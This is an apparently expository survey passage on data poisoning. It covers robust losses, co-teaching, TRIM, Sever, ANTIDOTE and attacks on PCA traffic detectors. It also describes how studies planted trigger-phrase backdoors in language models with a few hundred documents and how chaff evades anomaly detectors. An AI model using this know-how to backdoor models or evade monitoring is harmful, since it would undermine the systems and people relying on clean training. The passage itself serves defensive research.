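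However, the mean absolute error is hard to train with. Zhang and Sabuncu used it to train a network on correctly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The network's accuracy never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 epochs, whereas a network trained with cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven.

They therefore proposed the generalised cross-entropy loss,

L_q = (1 − f^q)/q,

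where q is greater than 0 and at most 1. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches −log f. At q = 1 it is 1 − f, which is half the mean absolute error. Training adjusts the weights to increase f, and the derivative of the loss determines how hard each example pulls. The table gives the factor by which each loss multiplies the gradient of f, leaving out the constant 2 for the mean absolute error.

| Probability given to the label | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
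|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4 | 1 |

Cross-entropy puts more weight on examples whose labels have a low predicted probability. This helps the network learn hard examples but also makes it memorise wrong labels faster. Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 still gives these examples extra weight, but far less.

Zhang and Sabuncu also describe a truncated version, which holds the loss constant for examples where f is at or below a threshold such as 0.5. Those examples then have no gradient and no effect on training. Most examples fall below the threshold early in training, so the method can't discard them all from the start. It first trains with the ordinary L_q, then alternates between choosing which examples to keep and training on them.

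### Choosing examples by their loss

Other methods keep the usual loss and select which examples to train on. The simplest is iterative trimmed loss minimisation, from *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018). It trains a model on all the data, keeps a fixed fraction of the examples, those with the lowest losses, and trains on them. It then selects again from the full data set, so an example dropped in one round can return in the next.

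A single model that selects its own training data may reinforce its mistakes. If it accepts a few wrong labels, it learns them, and their losses fall further. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks from different starting points and let each choose data for the other:

1. Take a batch of 128 examples and calculate both networks' losses on each one.
2. Let each network select the share R of the batch on which its own loss is lowest.
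3. Train each network on the examples that the other selected.
4. After each epoch, lower R until it reaches the expected share of correct labels.

The share of examples used for training in epoch T is R = 1 − τ·min(T/10, 1), where τ is the noise rate. If half the labels are wrong, the networks train on 96 of the 128 examples in epoch 5 and on 64 from epoch 10. The schedule is meant to discard wrong labels before the networks memorise them.

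Han and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from MNIST. In symmetric noise, a wrong label was equally likely to be any other class. In pair noise, each class had only one possible wrong label, which imitates confusion between similar classes. The table gives the test accuracy of several methods, including one that estimates the flip rates and corrects the loss.

| Training method | Symmetric, 20% wrong | Symmetric, 50% wrong | Pair, 45% wrong |
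|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 66.1% | 56.5% |
| Corrected loss | 98.8% | 79.6% | 0.2% |
| Co-teaching | 97.3% | 91.3% | 87.6% |

Co-teaching did much better than ordinary training under heavy noise, but at 20% noise the corrected loss did even better. The corrected loss failed completely under pair noise, probably because it estimated the flip rates badly and swapped the classes. Co-teaching had an advantage in these tests because Han and colleagues gave it the true noise rate.

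Trimming and co-teaching discard suspicious examples entirely, although the images may be good. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) discards only their labels. It fits a mixture of distributions to the losses to separate probably clean examples from probably mislabelled ones. It then adjusts the clean group's labels using the network's own predictions, while two networks jointly guess new labels for the other group. As in co-teaching, each network trains on the division made by the other. Li and colleagues reported substantial improvements over earlier methods on several benchmarks.

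### Errors made by people

Artificial flips are convenient for experiments, but *Step-E* (2025) notes that flips made without regard to class only roughly approximate the errors found in practice. Researchers therefore also use CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, for which people relabelled the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The original labels show which of the new ones are wrong.

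Clothing-1M is a larger test, with a million pictures from shopping websites, sorted into 14 categories. The labels come from the text around each picture, and *Drainage* (2025) reports that about 40% of them are wrong. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), two new losses reached 69.97% and 69.89% accuracy on Clothing-1M. One of them reached 72.16% on WebVision, a set of images from web searches. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports a variant of Zhang and Sabuncu's loss that did better than the original on Clothing-1M.

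Models trained with losses designed for noisy labels still misclassify about 30% of the clothing pictures. Wrong training labels may not be the only reason, since some categories may be hard to tell apart even with perfect labels. The wrong labels in these collections are ordinary mistakes, so the results provide little evidence about how well these losses would work against an attacker.

### False labels that look right

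The threshold task shows how selecting examples by loss can fail. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, every flipped example has a loss of 1 at the best threshold, so trimming the 20% with the highest loss removes exactly the flipped examples. But if the attacker flips the labels between 0.5 and 0.7, the learner chooses a threshold of 0.7 and every loss is zero, so loss can't be used to identify the flipped examples.

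A loss that rises smoothly near the boundary would not help. Trimming would then remove the points from about 0.6 to 0.8, half of which have correct labels. The mislabelled points between 0.5 and 0.6 would remain, and the new boundary would again fall at about 0.7.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied a real attack, FLIP, that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. The attacker trains networks on a copy of the data that contains an ordinary backdoor, with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, and records how their weights change. The attacker then searches for labels for the original images that would change a new network's weights in a similar way, and flips the 1,500 labels that this search ranks highest. No image in the victim's training data contains the trigger.

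These flips changed 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.6% to 89.5%, but the network classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer. In a second attack, it classified 94.7% of dogs with the trigger as cats. Zhao and colleagues note that a network's large capacity lets it memorise poisoned examples while still doing well on the rest.

Dey and Islam first ranked the training examples by the victim network's loss. False labels tended to have higher losses, but so did many correct labels. To catch 90% of the false labels, the filter also had to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack.

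This is a somewhat unfair test of co-teaching and DivideMix, which begin selecting examples early in training. Dey and Islam used a network that had already trained for 200 epochs and might by then have memorised random flips as well. Early losses may separate FLIP's labels from clean ones better, but Dey and Islam did not test this.

Dey and Islam tested Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, under conditions that largely avoid memorisation. The images' features came from DINOv2, a public network trained without the labels, and the model that judged each example had not been trained on that example's label. The comparison method used the same features to check whether each image was closer to another class's average than to its own class's average. Both methods deleted the same number of images, about 6% of the data, before Dey and Islam retrained the victim model.

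| Defence | Trucks with trigger classified as deer | Dogs with trigger classified as cats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Confident Learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Comparison with class averages | 0.2% | 25.7% |

Confident Learning failed to stop either attack, even without a memorising network. Some dogs look enough like cats for the false label to seem plausible. Dey and Islam counted 265 dog images that an attacker could relabel as cats without contradicting the labels of most of their nearest neighbours, but no truck images that an attacker could relabel as deer in this way.

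The better defence caught only 1.4% of the flips when the attacker in the dog attack chose them to avoid it. It also relies on DINOv2 representing the images well, which it does for everyday objects but may not do for medical scans or other unfamiliar data. Dey and Islam did not test robust losses against FLIP, but suggest doing so as a next step.

### Noisy-label methods on poisoned graphs

*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) tested noisy-label methods against deliberately flipped labels. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation database, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. One false label can therefore affect the predictions for many nodes.

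They compared three noisy-label methods with their own defence, CoLAT. CoLAT adapts FLORAL's approach of training against a simulated attacker. It flips labels that don't fit those of neighbouring nodes, then trains on the result. The attacks, NTK and SMulti, use simpler models that approximate the network to select which labels to flip. The table gives test accuracy on Cora ML, a citation data set.

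| Defence | No attack | NTK, 20% flipped | SMulti, 20% flipped | SMulti, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 53.8% | 49.3% | 35.6% |
| PIGNN | 82.4% | 51.6% | 69.1% | 48.9% |
| RTGNN | 63.0% | 47.8% | 51.5% | 43.6% |
| CRGNN | 80.9% | 54.3% | 49.3% | 34.2% |
| CoLAT | 83.8% | 66.9% | 74.7% | 67.4% |

Methods that tolerate random label noise can also help against an attacker, but this depends on the attack. PIGNN recovered a good deal of accuracy under SMulti but none under NTK, and CRGNN made little difference under either. On another citation data set, Citeseer, PIGNN reached 69.8% accuracy when SMulti flipped 20% of the labels, compared with 62.0% for CoLAT.

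Bissessur and colleagues argue that high loss is an unreliable sign of a wrong label, because a correctly labelled node may be hard to classify and losses change as the network trains. Replacing CoLAT's neighbour check with a simpler rule based on the classifier's loss cut its gain under SMulti from as much as 31 percentage points to about 5. The neighbour check works best when connected nodes usually belong to the same class, and it helped much less on a data set where they often don't. The data sets also had few labels. Flipping 10% of those in Cora ML changed only 28, and CoLAT restored 10 of these but flipped 13 correct ones.

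Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list generalised cross-entropy, co-teaching and trimmed loss minimisation among the defences against poisoning, on the grounds that they limit the influence of high-loss or inconsistent examples. They also warn that most defences used during training are largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and stealthy backdoors. Zhang and Sabuncu tested generalised cross-entropy on artificially generated noise, and Han and colleagues tested co-teaching on random label flips, so neither paper's results show that its method stops an attacker.

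### A few hundred documents

Co-teaching's schedule for discarding examples depends on the noise rate, and much of the theory also measures corruption as a fraction of the data. That fraction may matter less for a backdoor, since no clean example contains the trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on 72 language models that they trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens (words or parts of words). The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

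The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the fraction needed was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller data set). They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

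Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and more complex ones may require more poisoned documents. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training, though in a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. Still, a low noise rate does not guarantee safety, and a method that discards a fixed share of the data would have to delete vast amounts of good text to be sure of removing 250 poisoned documents.

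### Clean data that strengthens poison

Adding clean data can make an attack work better. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction for other or unnamed users, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions from "Michael" in German and still answered everyone else in English.

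The extra training steps don't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect. In a data set of 30,000 lists, German answers to Michael made up 0% of the total when all the lists were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and 0% when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues tested false labels on a network that could already classify handwritten digits. They trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then classified 9.8% of new, patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The network almost always classified patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the added images,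 so the poison was harmful on its own.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples tell the model what to associate with the unusual behaviour. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task. The model can fit these lists with a smaller change to its weights by linking German to the task, and this link has no effect on ordinary questions. Clean lists contain the task without the German influence, so the name becomes the better explanation. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

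L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. This is near the measured 72%, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the match is weak evidence for the explanation.

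The effect disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean lists, and another model learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them. The language experiments used two fairly small models and mostly trained only a small set of added weights.

The results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, whose models always trained on some clean data. In their fine-tuning experiments, every harmful request with a trigger had a counterpart without the trigger that was followed by a refusal, which gave the model the same kind of contrast. A defender who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears when the batch is combined with the rest of the data.

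Filtering out most of the poison may not be enough. Qwen3-8B began to learn the German backdoor when trained on 100,000 clean lists and about 500 poisoned ones. A filter that caught 90% of 5,000 poisoned lists would still leave 500.

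## Reducing the pull of outliers

A defender who cannot remove every poisoned example can still limit how far each one moves the model. This is an old aim of robust statistics, the study of estimates that change little when part of the data is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2020 that IoT gateways might limit the effect of outliers. They had in mind ANTIDOTE, a method of this kind that roughly halved an attacker's success in tests on traffic from a large network.

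Later methods have a proven limit on the damage a given share of poisoned data can do, wherever the attacker places it. The limit holds even if some of the poison goes undetected. Filters designed to detect poison have often failed, because an attacker can place forged examples where genuine ones would fall.

### One bad reading in five

Suppose a router reports traffic volumes of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and an attacker replaces the 12 with 1,000. The table shows the effect on two measures of the centre and two of the spread.

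| Measure | Honest readings | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 207.6 |
| Median | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 443 |
| Median absolute deviation | 1 | 1 |

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the readings' distances from their median. The distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 before the attack and 2, 1, 0, 1 and 990 after it, so the MAD is 1 both times. Statisticians often multiply the MAD by about 1.48 so that it matches the standard deviation for normally distributed data.

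The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push it arbitrarily far. A single bad reading among a million good ones can do this to the mean or the standard deviation, so their breakdown point is effectively zero. An attacker has to corrupt three of five readings to push their median arbitrarily far. In large data sets, the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) both have a breakdown point of 50%. This is the highest possible because an attacker who controls half the data could place an exact copy of the good readings somewhere else, and the data would not show which half was good.

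An attacker below the breakdown point can still do limited damage. Replacing the 8 and the 9 with 1,000 moves the median from 10 to 12. In a large sample of normally distributed readings, forging 10% of them can move the median by 0.14 standard deviations, forging 20% by 0.32, and forging 40% by 0.97. Any forged value above the final median has the same effect, so the attacker can choose readings that look ordinary.

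### Normal traffic as a few directions

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, tried to protect a detector of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. Nelson (2010) describes the work at greater length in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. The test data came from Abilene, a backbone with 12 nodes and 15 links that served the US research network Internet2.

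A flow is all the traffic that enters at one node and leaves at another, and Abilene had 144 of them. Every five minutes, the detector receives 54 totals rather than a measurement of each flow. There is one total for each direction of each link, and one each for the traffic entering and leaving each node. A flood along one flow can be hard to spot in totals that combine many flows.

However, the totals tend to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of their variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns from a week of data:

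1. Subtract each total's weekly mean.
2. Find the direction in the 54-dimensional space along which the measurements have the largest variance.
3. Among the directions at right angles to those already found, find the one with the largest variance, and repeat until there are four.

The four directions span what the detector treats as normal traffic, the normal subspace. For a new measurement x, the detector subtracts the mean c and removes the part that lies in this subspace. Write P for the operation that does so. What remains is the residual, and the detector raises an alarm if

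‖P(x − c)‖² > Q.

The threshold Q comes from a formula that assumes normally distributed residuals. Since traffic patterns change, the operator retrains the detector every week.

### Chaff that turns the subspace

An attacker planning a flood can first send useless traffic, called chaff, along the same flow while the detector is collecting training data. PCA builds the normal subspace from the directions of highest variance, so highly variable chaff can turn the subspace towards that flow. A later flood along the flow then leaves a smaller residual.

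Suppose ordinary traffic varies mostly in one direction, with a standard deviation of 10, while the target flow varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A PCA detector that keeps one direction will keep the first, so a flood on the target flow shows up entirely in the residual. If the attacker adds bursts of 40 units to a random 10% of the five-minute intervals, the target flow's standard deviation rises to 12. The target flow then becomes the main direction, and a flood along it leaves no residual. Chaff that rises and falls with ordinary traffic turns the main direction gradually instead. Chaff of this kind with a standard deviation of 10 turns it by about 45 degrees, which halves the squared residual of a flood.

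The researchers tried attackers with different amounts of information:

- An attacker who knows nothing about the traffic tosses a coin in each interval and adds either nothing or a fixed amount.
- An attacker who can see the traffic x(t) on the link where it enters the network adds (max(0, x(t) − a))^θ units, where a is usually the average traffic and θ sets the strength. Chaff therefore appears only when traffic is already high.
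- An attacker who can see every link, including future traffic, solves an optimisation problem. Such knowledge is unrealistic, but it gives an idea of how bad an attack could be. The solution puts all the chaff on the target flow.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) found that the detector missed 4% of floods after training on clean data. When the attacker could see one link and added an average of 10% to the traffic on the poisoned links, the detector missed 24%. Adding 4% doubled the original miss rate. Keeping more than four directions did not help.

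Nelson's later figures are somewhat higher. The same 10% of extra traffic raises the share of floods missed from 3.67% to 28%, or to 38% when the attacker sees everything. At 20% extra traffic, the one-link attack made the detector little better than random guessing at any alarm threshold.

### A little more each week

A sudden 10% rise in traffic might attract attention, and the current detector may flag some of the chaff before the next one trains on it. The attacker can avoid both problems by starting with a little chaff and adding more each week, so that each retrained detector accepts slightly more chaff than the last. The researchers call this a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating.

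When traffic on the poisoned links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The operator's filter removed only about 5% of the chaff traffic in the slower attacks, because the detector doing the filtering had trained on the previous week's poisoned traffic.

According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, the boiling frog attack needs much less chaff (the traffic an attacker adds) but takes moderately longer. The reduction is mostly in how much traffic increases each week. In Nelson's tests, an attacker with only one week needed about 18% more traffic to evade detection half the time. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% over three weeks, so the final level is nearly as high, but traffic never rises sharply from one week to the next.

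The multi-week tests used simulated traffic with no underlying drift. Nelson explains that Abilene's real traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA detector often performed badly even without an attack. The exact percentages are therefore only a limited guide to how the detector would perform on a working network.

### ANTIDOTE

ANTIDOTE keeps the structure of the detector and replaces the parts that outliers can easily distort.

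The spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements, replaces the mean as the centre. PCA-GRID, an algorithm published by Croux and colleagues in 2007, chooses the directions by looking for the largest median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the largest variance. In the example with bursts of 40 units, the target flow's standard deviation rises from 1 to 12, but its rescaled MAD rises only to about 1.1. Ordinary traffic still has a spread of 10, so the main direction stays close to where it was.

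No known method efficiently finds the exact direction with the largest MAD. PCA-GRID starts with a candidate direction and tries a grid of angles between it and each coordinate axis in turn, keeping any direction with a larger MAD. It then repeats the search over a narrower range of angles. After finding one direction, it removes that direction from the data and searches for the next.

The alarm threshold also had to change. The old formula assumes normally distributed residuals, but the real ones included more large values than a normal distribution would produce. With PCA-GRID's directions, the old threshold was so low that it would have flagged far too much ordinary traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which gives large values a higher probability, and sets the threshold at

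Q = m + b·ln(1/(2β)).

Here m is the median of the squared residuals, b is a measure of their spread based on the MAD, and β is the share of normal traffic the defender is willing to flag. If β is 0.1%, the threshold is m + 6.2b. A few huge residuals in the training data would barely affect m or b, so an attacker can't easily raise the threshold by adding them.

For any given amount of chaff, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original PCA detector. When chaff increased traffic by 10%, ANTIDOTE's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms stayed close to ideal. Averaged over all flows, it did slightly worse than PCA when there was no poisoning and better once chaff reached 5%.

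ANTIDOTE also slowed the boiling frog attack. After traffic had grown by 2% a week for ten weeks, floods evaded the original detector more than 50% of the time and ANTIDOTE less than 20% of the time. When traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the attacker's success against ANTIDOTE peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because the detector removed more and more of the chaff from its training data.

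These results are better than the breakdown point would predict. The breakdown point depends only on how many measurements are corrupted, however little each one changes. An attacker who sends chaff whenever traffic is above average may alter about half the intervals while adding only 10% to the total traffic, and one who sends a little all the time alters every interval. The MAD's 50% guarantee does not cover either case. The coin-tossing attack also changes about half the intervals, and it was one of the more effective attacks on ANTIDOTE, although the overall effect was small.

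The attacker who could see every link did worst against ANTIDOTE, because this attacker's chaff was optimised for PCA. Nelson thought it unlikely that any attack could make ANTIDOTE useless, but left finding the worst one as an open problem. The tests therefore cover attacks designed for PCA, but not attacks by someone who knows that ANTIDOTE is in use.

### Trimmed regression

In supervised learning, a robust method can also check how well the model fits each example's label. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) did this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the features. One of the paper's data sets contained patients' records and their doses of the anticoagulant warfarin.

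Their strongest attack is another version of the two-level gradient search that adjusts each poison point's response as well as its features. They also designed a much faster attack that needs only rough knowledge of the data. It draws points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data, moves each feature to one end of its permitted range, and gives each point the lowest or highest possible response, whichever increases the loss more. When the gradient attack poisoned a fifth of the training data, the median change in the predicted warfarin dose was 139% for one common type of regression.

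Older robust methods often failed against the gradient attack. Huber regression squares small errors but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size. RANSAC fits models to random subsets of the data and looks for one that leaves few outliers. The table gives the mean squared error on new house prices, relative to a model trained without poison. It also includes RONI, the defence that tests each example's effect before accepting it.

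| Defence | Relative error |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Huber regression | 198 |
| RONI | 71 |
| RANSAC | 4.7 |
| TRIM | 1.0 |

Jagielski and colleagues explain that the older methods look for points unlike the rest, whereas their poison is similar to the real data. Their own defence, TRIM, works like the trimmed training of neural networks. For n clean points and p poison points, the algorithm is as follows:

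1. Fit the regression to n points chosen at random from all n + p.
2. Calculate every point's error under the fitted model, and select the n points with the smallest errors.
3. Fit the regression again to those n points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

TRIM always stops, usually within a few dozen rounds. It took about 0.02 seconds on the house data. In all the reported tests with the two main types of regression, the model it trained had an error at most about 1% higher than that of a model trained on clean data.

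The guarantee holds for any poison. Let α = p/n, and let L be the loss of the best model on the clean data. If TRIM finds the n points and the model that give the lowest possible loss, then on some set of (1 − α)n clean points the model's mean squared error is at most

L/(1 − α).

TRIM could have selected the n clean points, whose total loss is nL, so the points it does select have a total loss of at most nL. At most αn of the selected points are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean, and the total loss of these clean points is also at most nL. When α is 20%, their average loss is therefore at most 1.25L.

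This guarantee does not by itself ensure a working defence. The theorem applies only if TRIM finds the best overall solution, which it may not, and it does not cover the other αn clean points.

Suppose a hospital has 100 genuine records. Eighty patients lack a certain gene variant and need 5 mg of a drug, and 20 have the variant and need about 2 mg. An attacker adds 20 forged records that list patients with the variant as needing exactly 5 mg. TRIM has to keep 100 of the 120 records. The genuine 2 mg doses vary slightly from patient to patient, while the forged doses fit perfectly, so TRIM gets the lowest loss by discarding all the genuine patients with the variant. The resulting model predicts a dose of 5 mg for everyone. It satisfies the theorem because it is accurate for the 80 patients without the variant, but its prediction for the other 20 is about 2.5 times the right dose.

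Jagielski and colleagues argue that if α is small, the error on most of the clean data should be close to the error on all of it. That would be reasonable if the subset were random, but an attacker can influence which points TRIM leaves out.

The defender also has to set how many points TRIM discards. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with estimates of the poisoned share from 0% to 10% and found that its effectiveness depended heavily on choosing the right estimate. If the estimate is too low, some poisoned points stay in the training data, and if it is too high, TRIM discards good data and may lose real patterns with it. Either mistake can increase the error on new data.

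### Filtering gradients

Judging examples one at a time becomes harder as the number of features grows. In data with 500 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean example lies about 22 units from the mean (√500 ≈ 22.4). An attacker can therefore place 1% of the data 22 units away in a single direction, which moves the mean by 0.22, without any of it being unusually far out. With 10,000 features, the typical distance is 100 units, and the same attack moves the mean by 1.

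But the forged points all lie in the same direction, while the genuine ones are spread across all 500 dimensions. This raises the variance along the attacker's direction from 1 to about 6. If a defender removes points until no direction has a variance above 2, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can move the mean by only about 0.1, however many features there are.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply this idea to gradients, so that it works with most training algorithms. Sever works as follows:

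1. Train a model in the usual way.
2. Calculate the gradient gᵢ of every example at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((gᵢ − ḡ)·v)².
5. If the variance along v is above a limit, remove the examples whose scores exceed a cut-off chosen at random below the highest score, and start again from step 1.

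Step 3 is the same calculation that finds the first principal component of network traffic. Sever uses it to detect poison by its high variance, although in the backbone detector it let high-variance poison pass as normal.

The guarantee assumes that the honest gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and that a fraction ε of the examples is corrupted. The attacker may see all the data before deciding which examples to replace, as with nasty noise. With probability at least 90%, Sever then returns a model whose average gradient on the true distribution is at most

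γ + O(σ√ε),

where γ allows for ordinary training that stops slightly early, and the O hides a constant factor. For a convex loss, a small gradient also means that the loss is close to the lowest possible. The number of features does not appear in the bound.

The square root arises because the gradients of all the examples average to zero at the end of training. If the clean examples still have an average gradient g, the poisoned examples must cancel it, so their average gradient must point the other way and be (1 − ε)/ε times as large, which is 99 times with 1% poison. Gradients of this size add roughly g²/ε to the variance. Once Sever has reduced the variance to a small multiple of σ², g can be at most a small multiple of σ√ε.

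The bound is proportional to the square root of ε, the fraction of poisoned data, so cutting that fraction from 1% to 0.01% reduces the bound only by a factor of ten. Diakonikolas and colleagues would prefer a bound proportional to ε, but say that this needs stronger assumptions about the clean data. The method can also perform poorly if clean gradients vary much more in a few directions than in the others, a pattern they describe as common in practice.

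Sever was tested on data about how strongly candidate drugs affect a protein, using forged examples that all lie in nearly the same place. In linear regression, the weights depend on each example's features multiplied by its response, summed over all examples. The attack calculates this sum for the clean data and adds forged points whose sum is its exact negative. The two sums cancel, so the best model has weights of zero and predicts the same value for every drug. The attack spreads the cancelling sum over many forged points so that each one looks unremarkable.

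With forged points equal to 10% of the clean data, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42. The alternatives had errors of 1.51 to 2.33, and the error without poison was 1.23. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter, because they mainly removed good data and so increased the share of poison. When there was very little poison, all the methods did better than ordinary training on the clean data, apparently because they removed some natural outliers.

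### Poison inside the accepted region

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks designed to get past outlier filters. The forged examples sit close together, inside the region that the filter accepts. A check of a forged example's nearest neighbours therefore finds other forgeries, as with the tight group of 11 flipped messages. A check for high loss can also fail, because the forgeries together pull the model towards themselves and may end up with a lower loss than the honest data.

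Diakonikolas and colleagues used this attack to test filters on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron, described by 5,116 features. An SVM trained on the clean emails misclassified 3% of new ones. The attacker then added forged emails equal to 1% of the training set, using 96 different settings of the attack. In the worst case for each of the alternatives to Sever, the error was between 13.4% and 20.5%. These alternatives were to

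- remove nothing;
- remove emails far from the average of their class;
- remove emails with a high loss;
- remove emails with a large gradient;
- remove emails whose gradient is far from the average gradient;
- use RANSAC.

No single setting defeated all the filters, so the attacker would benefit from knowing which one the victim used. Sever's worst error was 7.3%, much lower than the others' but still more than twice the error without poison.

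With 3% poison, Sever's error reached 13.5%. After the first round of training, some forged emails were on the correct side of the boundary and had a gradient of zero, so Sever gave them low scores. It could detect them only after it had removed other forgeries and the boundary had moved. A third round of filtering brought the error in the worst cases down to at most 7.4%. The researchers used the true amount of poison, which a real defender would not know, to decide how many emails to remove. None of the 96 settings was specifically designed to beat Sever.

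Much of this damage comes from the hinge loss that SVMs minimise. It is easier to minimise than the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes, but it gives an attacker's chosen points far more weight than one mistake each. Koh and colleagues point out that adding a fraction ε of poison can raise the best classifier's average 0-1 loss by at most ε. Any classifier that does better than that one on the poisoned data can therefore make only slightly more mistakes on the clean data. For the Enron emails, 1% poison could add about one percentage point to the error on the clean training emails if the classifier minimised the 0-1 loss, compared with increases of 10 points or more for the SVMs.

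### A limit on influence

TRIM and Sever can limit the damage without removing every poisoned example. Forged examples may stay in the training set if they fit the model well or have small gradients, since they then have little effect on the average loss. Limiting the damage is a more realistic aim than removing every forged example, because a forged example can be identical to a rare honest one.

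A limit on average damage is not enough against an attacker who cares about only a few inputs. The few hundred documents that can plant a backdoor in a language model have almost no effect on its average loss, so the limit could hold while the backdoor worked every time. The limit may also fail to protect the patients with the gene variant, although they make up a fifth of the hospital's records.

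Filters aimed at a particular kind of attack can do better, but they can also be easy to evade. Dey and Islam found this when an attacker chose false labels to get past their comparison with class averages.

An operator also can't assume that the removed examples are forged. TRIM discards as many points as its user specifies, even from clean data, and would discard all 20 genuine patients in the hospital example. On a network, the removed measurements might come from a device with an unusual but legitimate job. Removing them loses only a little training data, but blocking the device would cause a fault that its owner would notice.

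## Applying these defences to federated IoT networks

The attack that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2020 does not compromise the home gateways, so a gateway could in principle clean its own training data. But the detector they attacked has no labels to correct, and the share of malicious traffic at each gateway is unknown. Losses that tolerate wrong labels therefore do little to protect it. Methods that limit outliers are more likely to help, though they would probably discard some rare legitimate traffic too. The closest experiments mostly study a different attack, in which a malicious client flips labels.

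### How honest gateways learn from poison

DÏoT's gateways jointly train a separate model of normal traffic for each type of device. Nguyen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows exactly how the system works but controls only IoT devices, in fewer than half of the homes. Earlier attacks on federated learning usually needed control of the clients. In DÏoT the clients are the gateways, which should be harder to break into than a cheap camera.

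A compromised device keeps up its normal traffic and adds some malware traffic. The gateway collects the benign packets D and the malicious packets D_A, and trains on both as if they were all normal. It follows the protocol correctly and still sends the server a poisoned model. The attacker's main choice is the poisoned data rate,

PDR = |D_A| / |D|.

At a rate of 20%, the device sends 20 malicious packets for every 100 benign ones, so one sixth of the training data is malicious.

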